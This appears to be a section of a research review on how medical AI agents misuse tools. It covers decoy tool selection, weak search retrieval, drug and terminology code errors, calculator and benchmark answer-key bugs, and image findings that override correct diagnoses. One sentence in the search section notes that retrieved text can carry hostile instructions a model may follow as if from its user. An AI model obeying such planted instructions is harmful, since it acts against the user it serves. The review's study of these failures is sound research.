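A longer list of tools made things worse mainly for the small models. When every task included all six types of decoy, Qwen3-8B's share of decoy calls rose from 29.1% to 71.5%, while Llama 3.1 8B made so few calls that it completed only 4% of tasks. Most of the hosted models did slightly better with the longer list. GPT-5.2's share of decoy calls, for instance, fell from 17.8% to 11.8%. Anand and Chattaraj suggest that the extra decoys made capable models read the descriptions more carefully. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, as its share rose from 4.9% to 7.7%.

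These results come from 120 simple, non-clinical tasks with invented tool outputs. A hospital agent might have to choose between three creatinine searches that differ only in the laboratory they cover, and that could be harder than spotting a decoy.

### What reduces routing errors?

Rewriting the descriptions is probably the easiest remedy, but its measured effect is modest. When Anand and Chattaraj toned down the boastful wording of the "more powerful" decoys, the share of tasks in which GPT-4.1 called them fell from 57.9% to 49.2%. The average share of decoy calls among the three top-tier models hardly changed, from 7.9% to 7.5%. The new wording also removed some clues that a tool was a decoy, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of less boasting from the effect of fewer clues. For Meissa, a useful description of the localisation tool would make clear that a returned location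 doesn't confirm the finding.

An agent can also recover from a bad choice. Among 1,313 runs in which a model called a decoy, the model completed the task in 52% of those where it later switched to a correct tool, compared with 16% of the rest. Anand and Chattaraj therefore recommend checking each result and backtracking if it looks wrong. The benefit is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because stronger models are better at both recovering and completing tasks. They did not test the effect of adding such a check.

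Limiting the number of tool calls would stop an over-calling agent from searching endlessly, with little loss of accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that Meissa's accuracy was 55.6% with no tool rounds and 60.4% with up to three. Removing the limit added only 0.9 points. A limit of three suits questions about a single image but would be far too low for the long tasks in PhysicianBench.

Examples can teach a controller when to call a tool and when not to. ReflecTool retrieves solved cases from its memory, while Meissa learns from examples during training. When Chen and colleagues trained Meissa only on examples that used tools or other agents, its accuracy averaged 56.6% across their benchmarks. Adding examples of questions answered directly raised the average to 61.3%, although these examples may also have improved its medical reasoning.

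An agent can call the right tool and still fail if the tool returns a wrong answer. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models on 15,456 general-purpose cases, with disturbances to the tool's interface, the user's request, the tool's output or the software environment. Disturbed outputs caused the most trouble.

Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tool Failures*, treat unreliable tools as a routing problem too. Several chest X-ray models can all be suitable for the same task and still fail on different patients. Instead of picking the tool with the best average, they trained a controller to consult several and decide which to believe for each image. The controller gives a probability $\hat{p}$ that a disease is present, and the true answer $y$ is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. The main part of its reward in training is

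$$1 - (\hat{p} - y)^2.$$

The controller receives another 0.1 for a correct answer when most of the tools it consulted are wrong, and loses 0.1 for a wrong answer when most are right. It also receives 0.1 for using the required format. Suppose a patient has pneumonia but most of the tools miss it. A controller that answers 0.8 gets 0.96 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.16, while one that follows the majority and answers 0.2 gets 0.36 + 0.1 = 0.46. Gan and colleagues also train more often on images where the tools disagree, since those are the most useful for learning which tool to trust.

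The reported gains average 7.5% in accuracy and 6.8% in F1, a score that reflects both missed diseases and false alarms. The comparison included individual tools, fixed ways of combining them and other image models.

Gan and colleagues also show that an ideal selector, given the right answer in advance, would do much better than the best single tool. Real controllers can't be expected to close that whole gap. If five tools guessed yes or no at random, at least one would be right 97% of the time, but a controller would have no basis for picking it.

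## How do search, drug lookups and calculators go wrong?

An agent can choose the right tool, send it a sensible request and still get a wrong answer. A search engine ranks text by how closely it resembles the query, so the top result may not answer it. A drug lookup matches names and can return a product with almost the same name but a different dose. A calculator does the arithmetic correctly on whatever numbers it receives, so out-of-date numbers can give a wrong result.

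### How a search ranks passages

Many medical search tools for language models work like this:

1. Software cuts the documents into passages. A small model, the encoder, turns each passage into a vector (a long list of numbers), and texts on similar subjects get similar vectors.
2. The encoder does the same to the query.
3. The software scores each passage by how close its vector is to the query's.
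4. The passages with the highest scores go into the language model's input.

One common score is the cosine of the angle between the query's vector $\mathbf{q}$ and the passage's vector $\mathbf{d}$:

$$\text{sim}(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{d}) = \frac{\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{d}}{\lVert \mathbf{q} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{d} \rVert}$$

*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* describes systems that combine this method, called dense retrieval, with sparse retrieval, which matches keywords. Neither method's score includes a separate measure of how old a passage is, which patients it describes or whether it is true.

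For the apixaban patient, a search could return the outdated 2014 drug label, a trial in patients with leg clots, or a web page that misprints the creatinine threshold. All of these would rank high in the search because they are about apixaban doses. If the tool also returns dates and headings, the agent can see that the label is old and that the trial studied other patients. To catch the misprint, the agent needs a second source, such as the current FDA label. Retrieved text can also contain hostile instructions, which a model may follow as if they came from its user.

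### What 18 experts found in the search results

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of medical search in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. They took 100 questions from real patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and broke expert answers to them into 1,924 "must-have statements", single facts that an adequate answer needs. For each question, an encoder trained on PubMed search logs picked the top 16 passages from a collection that included PubMed, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia. Eighteen medical students, residents and fellows then judged the passages, as well as the answers that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B wrote with and without them.

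A passage counted as relevant if it at least partly supported one must-have statement. Only 21.8% of the passages did, which is three or four out of 16. For 31% of the questions, none did. All 16 passages together covered 40.7% of the must-have statements on average. (This measure doesn't separate outdated or mistaken passages from ones that are simply off the subject.)

The search did worse on exam questions, where 15.5% of passages were relevant, than on patients' questions, where 28.1% were. An exam question typically describes symptoms, but the facts needed to answer it may concern a disease it doesn't name. Kim and colleagues point out that the evidence a clinician needs often doesn't resemble the query, so ranking by resemblance can miss it.

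The models then used the retrieved passages poorly. Fewer than half of the passages they cited were relevant. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages it received, and Llama cited 27.4%.

In one case, a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious. The search returned passages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character, and Llama included some of this in its answer. In another, GPT-4o said the safest single dose of ibuprofen was 400 mg and cited a study that had used that dose, but the study measured how the body processes the drug, not which dose is safe. The ibuprofen error is much harder to spot because the citation is a real study of the right drug.

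### What this did to the answers

With search, the share of GPT-4o's answers that contained no false statement fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, and Llama's share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The share of complete answers also fell, by 2.5 percentage points for GPT-4o and 2.0 for Llama. These are small changes on 200 questions, and the experts agreed only moderately about what was factual.

The models also dropped correct information that they had given without search. Llama's coverage of must-have statements fell from 46.7% to 39.4% when the search found no evidence for them, and rose from 51.9% to 57.1% when the search found the evidence and Llama cited it. GPT-4o showed the same pattern with smaller changes. Perhaps the models treated the retrieved passages as a guide to what the answer should contain.

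Kim and colleagues also measured accuracy on 2,374 questions from five medical benchmarks and on 1,278 published cases from the medical journal JAMA. They tried the ordinary search and an improved one. In the improved search, the model first answered without searching, then used its reasoning as the query, and a separate checker removed passages that looked irrelevant. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without search.

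| Model | Benchmarks, ordinary search | Benchmarks, improved search | JAMA cases, ordinary search | JAMA cases, improved search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the table, lost the most from ordinary search, which fits the break-even rule. But public benchmarks and published cases mostly test established knowledge, which a strong model has already learned. Kim and colleagues expect search to be more useful for recent guidelines, a hospital's own protocols and patient records, but their tests include little of this material.

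The study also allowed only one search per question. An agent can read the results and search again with better terms, as ReflecTool's liver cancer example showed. But a reworded query can also send the search in the wrong direction. In one child's case, the model's first guess was parvovirus B19. The reworded query therefore targeted parvovirus and found no evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis, a bacterial infection spread by ticks. An agent that keeps searching for support for its first guess could repeat this mistake, so at least one query should describe the patient's findings without naming a diagnosis.

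A citation is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. Software can easily catch references that match nothing the search returned, and such a check would have flagged 11.1% of GPT-4o's references and 34.5% of Llama's. Kim and colleagues searched by hand for a sample of these flagged references and couldn't confirm the existence of 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's. Only reading the study would have caught the 400 mg dose, so even when a reference is real, someone has to open it, find the particular fact, and check its date and which patients it covers.

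### From a name to a code

Drug and terminology lookups turn free text into a code that other software can use. Ahn, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe a typical process in *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization*. When a clinician has written "CP", the language model decides from the context that this means chest pain and sends "chest pain" to a vocabulary server. The server returns several candidate codes, and the model picks one. The model can misread the abbreviation, the server can leave out the right code, or the model can choose the wrong candidate. In each case, the wrong code is still a real one with an official name.

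| Error | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Brand | Benadryl contains diphenhydramine in the US but other antihistamines in the UK | The country and the ingredient |
| Salt | Metoprolol succinate, usually taken once a day, becomes metoprolol tartrate, usually taken twice | The full ingredient name |
| Strength | A 5 mg apixaban tablet becomes a 2.5 mg one | The strength in the returned name |
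| Route | Timolol eye drops become timolol tablets | The dose form |
| Near-synonym | "Adverse reaction to drug" becomes "Adverse reaction" | The full name of the code |
| Version | The code was valid two years ago | The code's status and the release date |

None of these errors can be seen from the code alone, but most are visible in the official name, so a good safeguard is to show that name next to the original text.

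Brand names are a problem even for recent models. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested four models on Indian outpatient prescriptions, and its counts imply 600 runs per model. Each model made up medication details between 446 times (Muse Spark 1.2) and 600 times (GPT-5.6), or roughly once per run. Most of these errors were wrong generic names. The prescriptions don't print generic names, so the models had to infer them. The obvious remedy is a tool that looks up the ingredients of a brand, as long as it covers Indian brands.

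### How often models get codes wrong

Models are very bad at recalling codes without a lookup. Ahn and colleagues gave their system 48 medication names to code. With the vocabulary server switched off, it got none right. Of its answers, 10.4% were codes that didn't exist and 89.6% were real codes for something else. With the server on, all 48 codes matched their names.

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to assign SNOMED CT codes to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. Without a lookup, 10.9% to 19.3% of the codes they produced didn't exist in the current US edition. Even when the researchers marked the phrases, the models chose the right code only 30% to 45% of the time.

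Each SNOMED CT code ends in a check digit calculated from the other digits, so software can catch most invented codes by recalculating it. By the published figures, at least 96% of the distinct invented codes broke the format rules, nearly always because of this digit. But this check can't catch a real code with the wrong meaning, which was the problem in most of the failures in Ahn and colleagues' study. It also accepts retired codes, which made up 3% to 5% of the models' distinct codes, and codes that only one organisation uses, such as those of the US health company Kaiser Permanente.

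GPT-5.2 sometimes switched to a different vocabulary. For MCV, the average volume of a red blood cell, it once gave a correct LOINC code instead of a SNOMED CT one. Another time it gave the LOINC code for the size of a tumour.

Born and colleagues then added a lookup that offered the five closest SNOMED CT names for each phrase. Invented codes almost disappeared, with none from GPT-5.2 and one from each Claude model. It is unclear whether the lookup also made the codes more accurate. Opus's F1 score fell from 61.2% to 22.6%, but its score on a stricter measure, which compares the labelled text character by character, rose from 9.0% to 14.6%. Both scores with the lookup were far below those of KIRI, a dictionary-based program, which scored 77.6% and 50.5%.

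Some of this gap probably comes from the test. Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, whose software produced much of the answer key, and they acknowledge that this favours their product. They also retrained KIRI on the new labels, but not the language models. The lookup was also basic. Many of the phrases that gave the models trouble were abbreviations such as MCH and RDW, which look little like the official names. The model can't pick the right code if it isn't among the five candidates.

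Other lookups have done much better. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025) gave 33 models the results of a search engine for primary-care codes, and 28 of the models reached an F1 score above 0.8. Most models invented almost no codes. In Ahn and colleagues' wider test, which also covered procedures and measurements, independent experts judged 8.5% of the system's codes completely wrong, compared with 24.6% of the codes that human experts had already assigned in the hospital's database. A lookup makes it very likely that a code exists, but whether it is the right code depends on the search behind it and has to be measured separately.

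### Right answers about the wrong drug

A good set of drug lookups can help an agent a lot. In *TxAgent*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built an agent of the same name on the small model Llama-3.1-8B. It has 211 tools, many of which query FDA drug labels, and a separate model that finds suitable tools for each step. On 3,168 multiple-choice questions about drugs, TxAgent scored 93.8%, compared with 76.4% for GPT-4o without tools. It scored about the same when the questions used only brand names (93.6%) or only generic names (93.7%).

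When Gao and colleagues replaced the tools with GPT-4o, which imitated each tool's output from its description, TxAgent's score dropped to 72.7%. The imitated outputs had the right form but came from GPT-4o's memory. The drop is a fair estimate of how much real data helps on these questions, though the questions favour TxAgent because they come from the same FDA labels that its tools search.

A harder version of the test replaced each drug's name with a description of its uses, effects and interactions. The table shows identifying the drug and answering the question separately.

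| | Named the right drug | Answered correctly | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TxAgent | 60.1% | 90.4% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 85.9% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.6% | 85.3% | 20.1% |

On about a third of the questions, TxAgent identified the wrong drug but still answered correctly. Similar drugs often share warnings, and multiple-choice options make guessing easier, so the mistake often didn't affect the answer. It would matter more in a hospital, because the agent might then look up the dose of the wrong drug. Tests of drug agents should grade the identification separately from the final answer.

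A drug lookup can miss a contraindication when the label uses different words from the search. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a patient has high blood pressure and second-degree AV block, a fault in the heart's electrical signals. TxAgent retrieved ten drugs for high blood pressure, searched FDA labels for contraindications that mention "AV block", removed the two drugs it found and offered the rest. But US labels for some beta blockers, including atenolol, use the phrase "heart block greater than first degree" instead. A search for the exact phrase "AV block" would miss these and leave an unsuitable drug on the list. Reading the contraindications for each remaining drug would be safer, but it would take eight more calls.

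TxAgent has scored lower on other questions. *CureAgent* (2025), an entry in the CURE-Bench competition on drug treatment questions, lists scores of 65.2 and 69.3 for it. This doesn't contradict the original results, because the questions are different, but it suggests that scores above 90% won't carry over to every set of drug questions. *MedAI* (2025), another entry, improved TxAgent by adding DailyMed as another source of drug labels. The new lookup was less selective than TxAgent's, so it could replace several calls with one but also returned more text for the model to read.

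### Exact arithmetic on the wrong numbers

Calculators are the clearest success among these tools. According to Ahn's review, Goodell and colleagues gave agents purpose-built clinical calculators, and error rates fell from 88% to 16% for the LLaMA-based agents and from 64% to 4.8% for the GPT-based agents. The calculators worked better than letting the agents look up the formula or write their own code. The remaining difference between the two groups presumably comes from how well each model chose the calculator and filled in its inputs.

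Converting between opioids is one example of what can still go wrong. Doctors compare opioids by converting each daily dose into morphine milligram equivalents (MME), the amount of morphine with roughly the same effect. For a fentanyl skin patch, they multiply its strength in micrograms per hour by 2.4. A patient with a 50-microgram-per-hour patch is therefore on 120 MME a day, well above the 50 MME at which US guidance advises extra caution.

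| Fault | Calculation | MME per day | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 × 2.4 | 120 | |
| Last month's weaker patch | 25 × 2.4 | 60 | The date of the prescription |
| Micrograms per day, not per hour | 1,200 × 2.4 | 2,880 | Labelled units or an upper limit |
| Wrong conversion factor | 50 × 0.13 | 6.5 | A test case with a known answer |

Every multiplication in the table is exact, and only 2,880 looks impossible. The 6.5 would make a patient on a strong opioid look like someone who takes hardly any. Even the correct figure can mislead if the agent misuses it. MME helps doctors judge a patient's overall opioid exposure, but it isn't safe for choosing a replacement dose, because patients are often less tolerant of a new opioid than of the one they are used to.

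The factor of 0.13 is a real bug. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) reports it in the software behind MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test of medical calculation. Older US conversion tables give 0.13 for fentanyl tablets that dissolve in the mouth, so the bug may have started with someone confusing routes of administration.

Some developers make unit conversion a separate step. *MeNTi* (2025) describes an agent that can call a unit converter while filling in a calculator's inputs, and tests it on 100 cases with a set of 281 medical tools. The model no longer has to do the conversion itself, but it still has to identify which unit the record uses.

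### Two thousand calculators from abstracts

Most published risk scores never become an online calculator. In *AgentMD*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 search PubMed and write 2,164 calculators from the abstracts it found. Three people then checked the 50 most cited calculators and a random 50 of the others. They judged the calculation rules correct in 87.6% of cases and the interpretation of the results correct in 89.0%. In 500 tests with made-up patients, the calculators agreed with a manual calculation 91.6% of the time. On 100 harder tests written by hand, many close to a cut-off between risk groups, the figure was 84.0%.

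The tests are weakest for calculators with no existing online version, which are the ones that most need testing. The checkers compared each calculator with an online version when there was one, but 96% of the randomly chosen calculators had none, so the checkers could compare their code only with the abstract. If the abstract left out a criterion that the full article included, the calculator and the manual check would give the same wrong score.

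AgentMD with GPT-4 answered 87.7% of 350 exam-style questions correctly, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4 without the calculators. It chose the right calculator in 82.3% of cases. AgentMD with GPT-3.5 did so in 66.3%, which was worse than always taking the search engine's top result (72.3%).

Real notes were harder. Jin and colleagues ran 16 common calculators on 698 emergency department notes, and physicians reviewed the five highest-risk patients for each. About 81% of the patients were suitable for the calculator. Among those who were at least partly suitable, the physicians judged 52.3% of the calculations correct and 28.5% partly correct. Two calculators did especially badly, the HEART score for chest pain and a rule for neck injuries, because the agent made wrong assumptions about values that the notes didn't contain. (Reviewing only the highest scores probably makes the results look worse,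 since any error that inflates a score moves the patient up the list.)

A calculator can prevent this error by not running when an input is missing, or it could return a range. For example, if the known items of a score add up to 4 and the missing item is worth zero to two points, the agent can report "4 to 6" and name the missing item. The clinician then knows what to ask the patient.

### When the answer key is wrong

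*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), the main public test of these skills, has 1,047 patient notes, each with a question that requires one of 55 common calculators. The best model at the time, GPT-4, got 50.9% right even with a worked example in its prompt. When the models had no example, most of their errors came from getting the formula wrong.

Krohn-Grimberghe tested this by putting the formula in the prompt. Without extra training, accuracy rose from 51.9% to 81.5% for one mid-range model, GLM-4.6V, and from 36.0% to 85.5% for another, GLM-4.7, on a smaller sample. Much of the benchmark's difficulty is therefore in remembering formulas, which an agent with a calculator doesn't have to do.

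The same audit found over 20 errors in the 55 calculators. The code for HOMA-IR, a measure of insulin resistance, multiplied where it should have divided. The code for SIRS, a set of signs of severe inflammation, left out one criterion. In a score for long-term illnesses, someone had typed "liver_diease" for "liver_disease", so every patient with liver disease got zero points for it. The program returned a normal-looking score each time and never reported an error. One test patient with liver disease would have exposed the bug. (Krohn-Grimberghe worked alone, with language models to help review the code, and some of the listed fixes update a formula to a newer version instead of correcting a mistake.)

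The benchmark's answers have problems too. Khandekar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to match notes to calculators and GPT-4 to extract the values. Medical professionals then checked the values, and scripts calculated the results. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate every answer five times, with web search and code but without seeing the original. They accepted a new answer only if at least four of the five runs agreed, with a small allowance for near misses. Of the 887 answers they accepted, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and for another 66 the result was that the score couldn't be calculated from the note. On this basis, at least 27% of the 1,047 original answers are probably wrong.

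In one case, the original pipeline seems to have mistaken a patient's haemoglobin for albumin, a blood protein, which gave a value no living person could have. In another, the question asked for a sodium correction meant for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low. The right response is to decline, but the original answer key could give no credit for declining.

Physicians then worked out the answers to 50 of the most disputed cases themselves. They agreed with the new answers 74% of the time and with the original ones 20% of the time. Neither figure applies to the whole benchmark, because these cases had the worst disagreements. Five runs of the same model can all make the same misreading. The corrected key still has errors, since the physicians disagreed with the new answers in 26% of these cases.

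Because of the mistakes in the original answer key, a model that gave every recalculated answer would match it on only about 68% of the 887 questions. Four leading models from early 2026 scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against that key, so it was of little use for comparing them. Using the corrected answers raised their scores by 16 to 23 points. Small differences on the original benchmark, such as the drop Liao and colleagues saw when they added tools, deserve some caution for the same reason.

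Developers also train models on such answers, so the errors can affect the model as well as its score. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, one to match the original answers and the other to match the recalculated ones. On the 50 questions that the physicians had answered, the copy trained with the original answers averaged 38.4% late in training, and the copy trained with the recalculated answers averaged 51.9%.

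## What happens when an image model reports a false finding?

An agent often accepts a false finding from an image model, even when it would have read the image correctly by itself. Image models also rarely indicate that a finding may be false. They can return a precise measurement of the wrong thing, like the calculators that did exact arithmetic on outdated numbers.

### An exact ratio from a wrong outline

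Glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, is a good example. Doctors look for it partly by examining the optic disc, the round area at the back of the eye where the nerve leaves. Glaucoma tends to enlarge the cup, a hollow in the middle of the disc. The vertical cup-to-disc ratio is the height of the cup divided by the height of the disc. *REFUGE2 Challenge* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) links ratios above 0.7 to a higher risk of glaucoma.

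The cup-to-disc ratio is the height of the cup divided by the height of the disc, both measured from the segmenter's outlines. If the disc is 200 pixels tall and the cup is 90, the ratio is 0.45. If the photograph has poor contrast and the segmenter draws the cup too large, at 150 pixels, the ratio becomes 0.75. Both values are possible in a real eye, and the two decimal places come from the division and don't reflect how well the segmenter found the edge.

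A change of camera can be enough to cause such errors. Fang and colleagues note that models trained on images from one camera or population generally do worse on others. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) notes that segmenters in use rarely come with any quality control. It proposes comparing the shape of each new outline with a set of reference outlines, which should catch unusual ones. But *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (2026) points out that even strong segmenters sometimes draw outlines that are anatomically plausible and still wrong.

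A missed structure is even harder to detect. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026) tests uncertainty scores for each structure that a segmenter outlines. When the segmenter misses a structure entirely, there is no outline to score, so the study counts these misses separately as undetectable failures.

### How three outlines spoiled 178 right answers

In *Not All Evidence Is Admissible* (November 2026), Zhang, Catalano and colleagues measured how such errors affect an agent. They gave 400 photographs of the back of the eye to Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that can read images, and asked whether each eye had glaucoma. Three general-purpose segmenters outlined the disc and cup in each photograph. A "card" showed each result as an outline on the photograph, along with the cup-to-disc ratio. The model answered every question eight times, and the majority answer counted.

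Giving the model all three cards changed 178 of its 400 answers (44.5%) from right to wrong. Zhang and colleagues call this evidence hijacking, in which a wrong tool output enters the model's context and overrides an otherwise correct judgement.

They then sorted the eyes by how many of the three cards were wrong, counting a card as wrong if its ratio was more than 0.10 from the true value. Accuracy was 0.83 with no wrong cards, 0.61 with one, and below 0.5 with two or three. Every eye had three cards, so the amount of input can't explain the drop. Photographs that are hard to segment may also be harder for the model, but that can't explain all of the drop, because the same model was up to 0.36 more accurate on the same eyes when Zhang and colleagues filtered the cards first.

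Even accurate cards seem to have done some harm. In the group with no wrong cards, the model scored 0.83 with all three "correct" cards, while the filtered version apparently scored 0.14 higher, at about 0.97. The filtered version was never more than 0.07 away from the model alone, so the model alone must have scored about 0.9 in this group, which is also better than its score with the cards. Perhaps the definition of a correct card was too generous. A true ratio of 0.65 reported as 0.74 would count as correct, although the two values fall on opposite sides of the 0.7 line.

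### Why the summary score hardly moved

Zhang and colleagues' main measure for this task was balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on glaucoma cases and its accuracy on other eyes. The model scored 0.636 alone and 0.627 with all three cards. Someone who saw only these scores would conclude that the segmenters made almost no difference.

The mix of eyes explains this. Fang and colleagues, who released the photographs, list 80 eyes with glaucoma and 320 without in each of their two 400-image evaluation sets, so each eye with glaucoma counts four times as much as each eye without it. The counts below are an illustration, chosen to match both published scores and the 178 spoiled answers.

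| | Right, of 320 eyes without glaucoma | Right, of 80 eyes with glaucoma | Right in total | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 303 | 26 | 329 (82%) | 0.636 |
| With all three cards | 125 | 69 | 194 (49%) | 0.627 |

In this example, the cards make the model diagnose glaucoma far more often. It raises 178 more false alarms, which lower balanced accuracy by 178/640 = 0.278, and catches 43 more real cases, which raise it by 43/160 = 0.269. The score falls by only 0.009, even though the model gets 135 fewer answers right.

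Ordinary accuracy can also be misleading. A model that called every eye normal would score 80% on these photographs, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing. A test report should give results for sick and healthy patients separately. It should also count how many right answers the tools made wrong and how many wrong answers they made right, the two quantities in the break-even rule.

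### Why more input can leave a model worse off

A segmenter calculates its outline from the photograph, so the outline can't add any information about the eye. A perfect reader of images would neither gain nor lose by seeing it, but a real model does both. Zhang and colleagues explain this with the theory of "usable information" that Xu, Zhao and colleagues present in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). An encrypted message contains as much information as the plain text, but a reader who can't break the code can't use it, so decrypting the message creates usable information. Similarly, an outline can help a model that has trouble finding the edge of the cup.

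Zhang and colleagues define the usable information in a set of tool outputs $A$, for one case, as

$$v_x(A) = \log q(y \mid x, A) - \log q(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ is the correct answer, and $q$ is the probability that the model gives to that answer. Suppose the model alone gives 70% to the correct answer, "no glaucoma". A good outline that raises this to 90% has a value of $\log(0.9/0.7) = 0.25$. A wrong one that lowers it to 20% has a value of $-1.25$, and the model now gives the wrong answer. A negative value doesn't always change the answer. A fall from 90% to 60% has a value of $-0.41$, but the model still favours the right diagnosis.

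The argument then has four steps:

1. Xu and colleagues prove that extra input never has negative value on average, provided that the predictor has what they call optional ignorance. This means that it can make the same prediction whatever the extra input contains.
2. A language model with fixed weights doesn't have this option. Everything in its context goes into the calculation of its answer, and an instruction to disregard a card only adds more text.
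3. A wrong card can therefore lower the probability of the right answer, which makes $v_x(A)$ negative.
4. Software outside the model can withhold the card, which restores the option to ignore it. This filter could also admit every card or none, so the best possible filter does at least as well as either of those policies.

The guarantee in step 4 applies only to the best possible filter, and a poor filter could do worse than none. The theory also doesn't predict how strongly a particular model will react to a wrong card, so someone has to measure that.

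### A checker that can't see the draft answer

To address this, Zhang and colleagues add a separate checker that selects which cards the answering model may see. The checker receives the image and all the cards, but not the draft answer or the reasoning behind it, so a diagnosis the model has already reached can't bias the selection. It compares each outline with the photograph and looks for conflicts between cards. The comparison with the photograph takes priority over agreement between cards, because several tools can agree and all be wrong. The answering model then receives the image and the admitted cards.

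The tests covered glaucoma, 431 children's chest X-rays that might show pneumonia, and three sets of medical exam questions. The cards contained findings, written reports and similar past cases for the X-rays, and passages from a literature search for the exam questions. The first two columns give balanced accuracy and the third gives ordinary accuracy.

| What the answering model received | Glaucoma | Pneumonia | Exam questions |
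|---|---|---|---|
| No cards | 0.636 | 0.676 | 65.0% |
| All cards | 0.627 | 0.821 | 72.3% |
| Randomly chosen cards, as many as the checker admitted | 0.637 | 0.803 | 71.8% |
| Only the cards that the checker rejected | 0.659 | 0.579 | 69.7% |
| Only the cards that the checker admitted | 0.730 | 0.837 | 72.9% |

The random filter is the right comparison because a checker both removes bad cards and shortens the input, and a shorter input alone might help a model that long inputs confuse. Zhang and colleagues' random filter admits the same number of cards for each case as the checker did. If the checker admits one outline of a particular eye, the random filter also admits one, chosen at random. Any difference between their results can therefore only come from which cards they admitted.

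For glaucoma, using the checker raised the score by 0.103 over passing everything on. The random filter raised it by 0.010, so the other 0.093 came from choosing well. For pneumonia, the checker's total gain was only 0.016, which understates the benefit of its selection. Most of the X-ray cards were useful, so deleting some at random lowered the score by 0.018. The checker scored 0.034 higher than random deletion.

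One result fits this account less well. The model scored higher on glaucoma with the cards that the checker rejected than with no cards. Those cards may have made the model diagnose glaucoma more often, which can raise balanced accuracy.

Letting the answering model judge the tools itself worked worse. It scored 0.606 for glaucoma when it called the segmenters and read their raw outputs. A ReAct agent built on the same model scored 0.544, though without the eight-answer vote. Discussion among agents didn't solve the problem either; the best of three multi-agent systems that read the same cards scored 0.650.

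### How far can one trust the checker?

The checker still accepted about one in five wrong outlines. If all three outlines of an eye are wrong and the checker's errors are independent, at least one outline gets through about half the time. The checker also rejected 13% of correct outlines for eyes with glaucoma and 24% for other eyes.

The checker is the same model as the one that answers, so it is a little surprising that it works at all. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, as judges of answers to medical image questions. The models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers, and all six were more likely to accept their own errors than another model's. Hiding a model's first wrong answer from it didn't help much. When it solved the problem again, it made the same or a compatible error in 79.0% of cases.

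The difference probably comes from what the checker has to do. Judging whether a diagnosis is right means solving the whole problem again, while judging whether a drawn line follows a visible edge is a much narrower task. Jin, Zhao and colleagues' remedy also narrows the task, by turning a disputed answer into one specific question about the image. The model answers that question without seeing either of the competing diagnoses. An early version withdrew approval from 23.9% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but also from 12.1% of the right ones.

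If this explanation is correct, a checker needs something it can compare with the image. An outline is ideal, but a report with only "pneumonia likely" leaves very little to check. Developers could have image tools return the region behind each finding as well as the label.

The glaucoma gain may be smaller in a hospital. The three segmenters were general-purpose models and made many errors, whereas a hospital would probably use one built for the optic disc. With better tools, the gain might be closer to the 0.016 for pneumonia. A result of 0.730 is still poor for a screening test, since the error rates for the two groups of eyes average 27%.

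### Four Claude models and a false finding

Zhang and colleagues' experiment used small models. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, August 2026) reports a pilot with four of Anthropic's Claude models and 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Each model first answered from the image alone, then answered again after receiving a finding that contradicted the correct answer. In one condition, the false finding came from an image analysis tool that the model could call. In another, the same claim appeared in the conversation as a radiologist's remark.

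Only questions that a model had first answered correctly were eligible. Giving up one of these answers is a commission error, the usual term for abandoning a correct judgement because an automated aid contradicted it. The last column comes from a repeat of the tool condition with an added instruction for the model to check automated findings against the image.

| Model | Eligible questions | Gave up the right answer: tool | Radiologist's remark | Tool, with instruction to verify |
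|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 83% | 89% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 43% | 86% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 20% | 87% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 8% | 77% | 8% |

The counts are very small. The 8% for Opus 5 is a single question, and most of the percentages could easily be off by 20 points. Still, no model followed the tool on a question where it had not followed the radiologist's remark.

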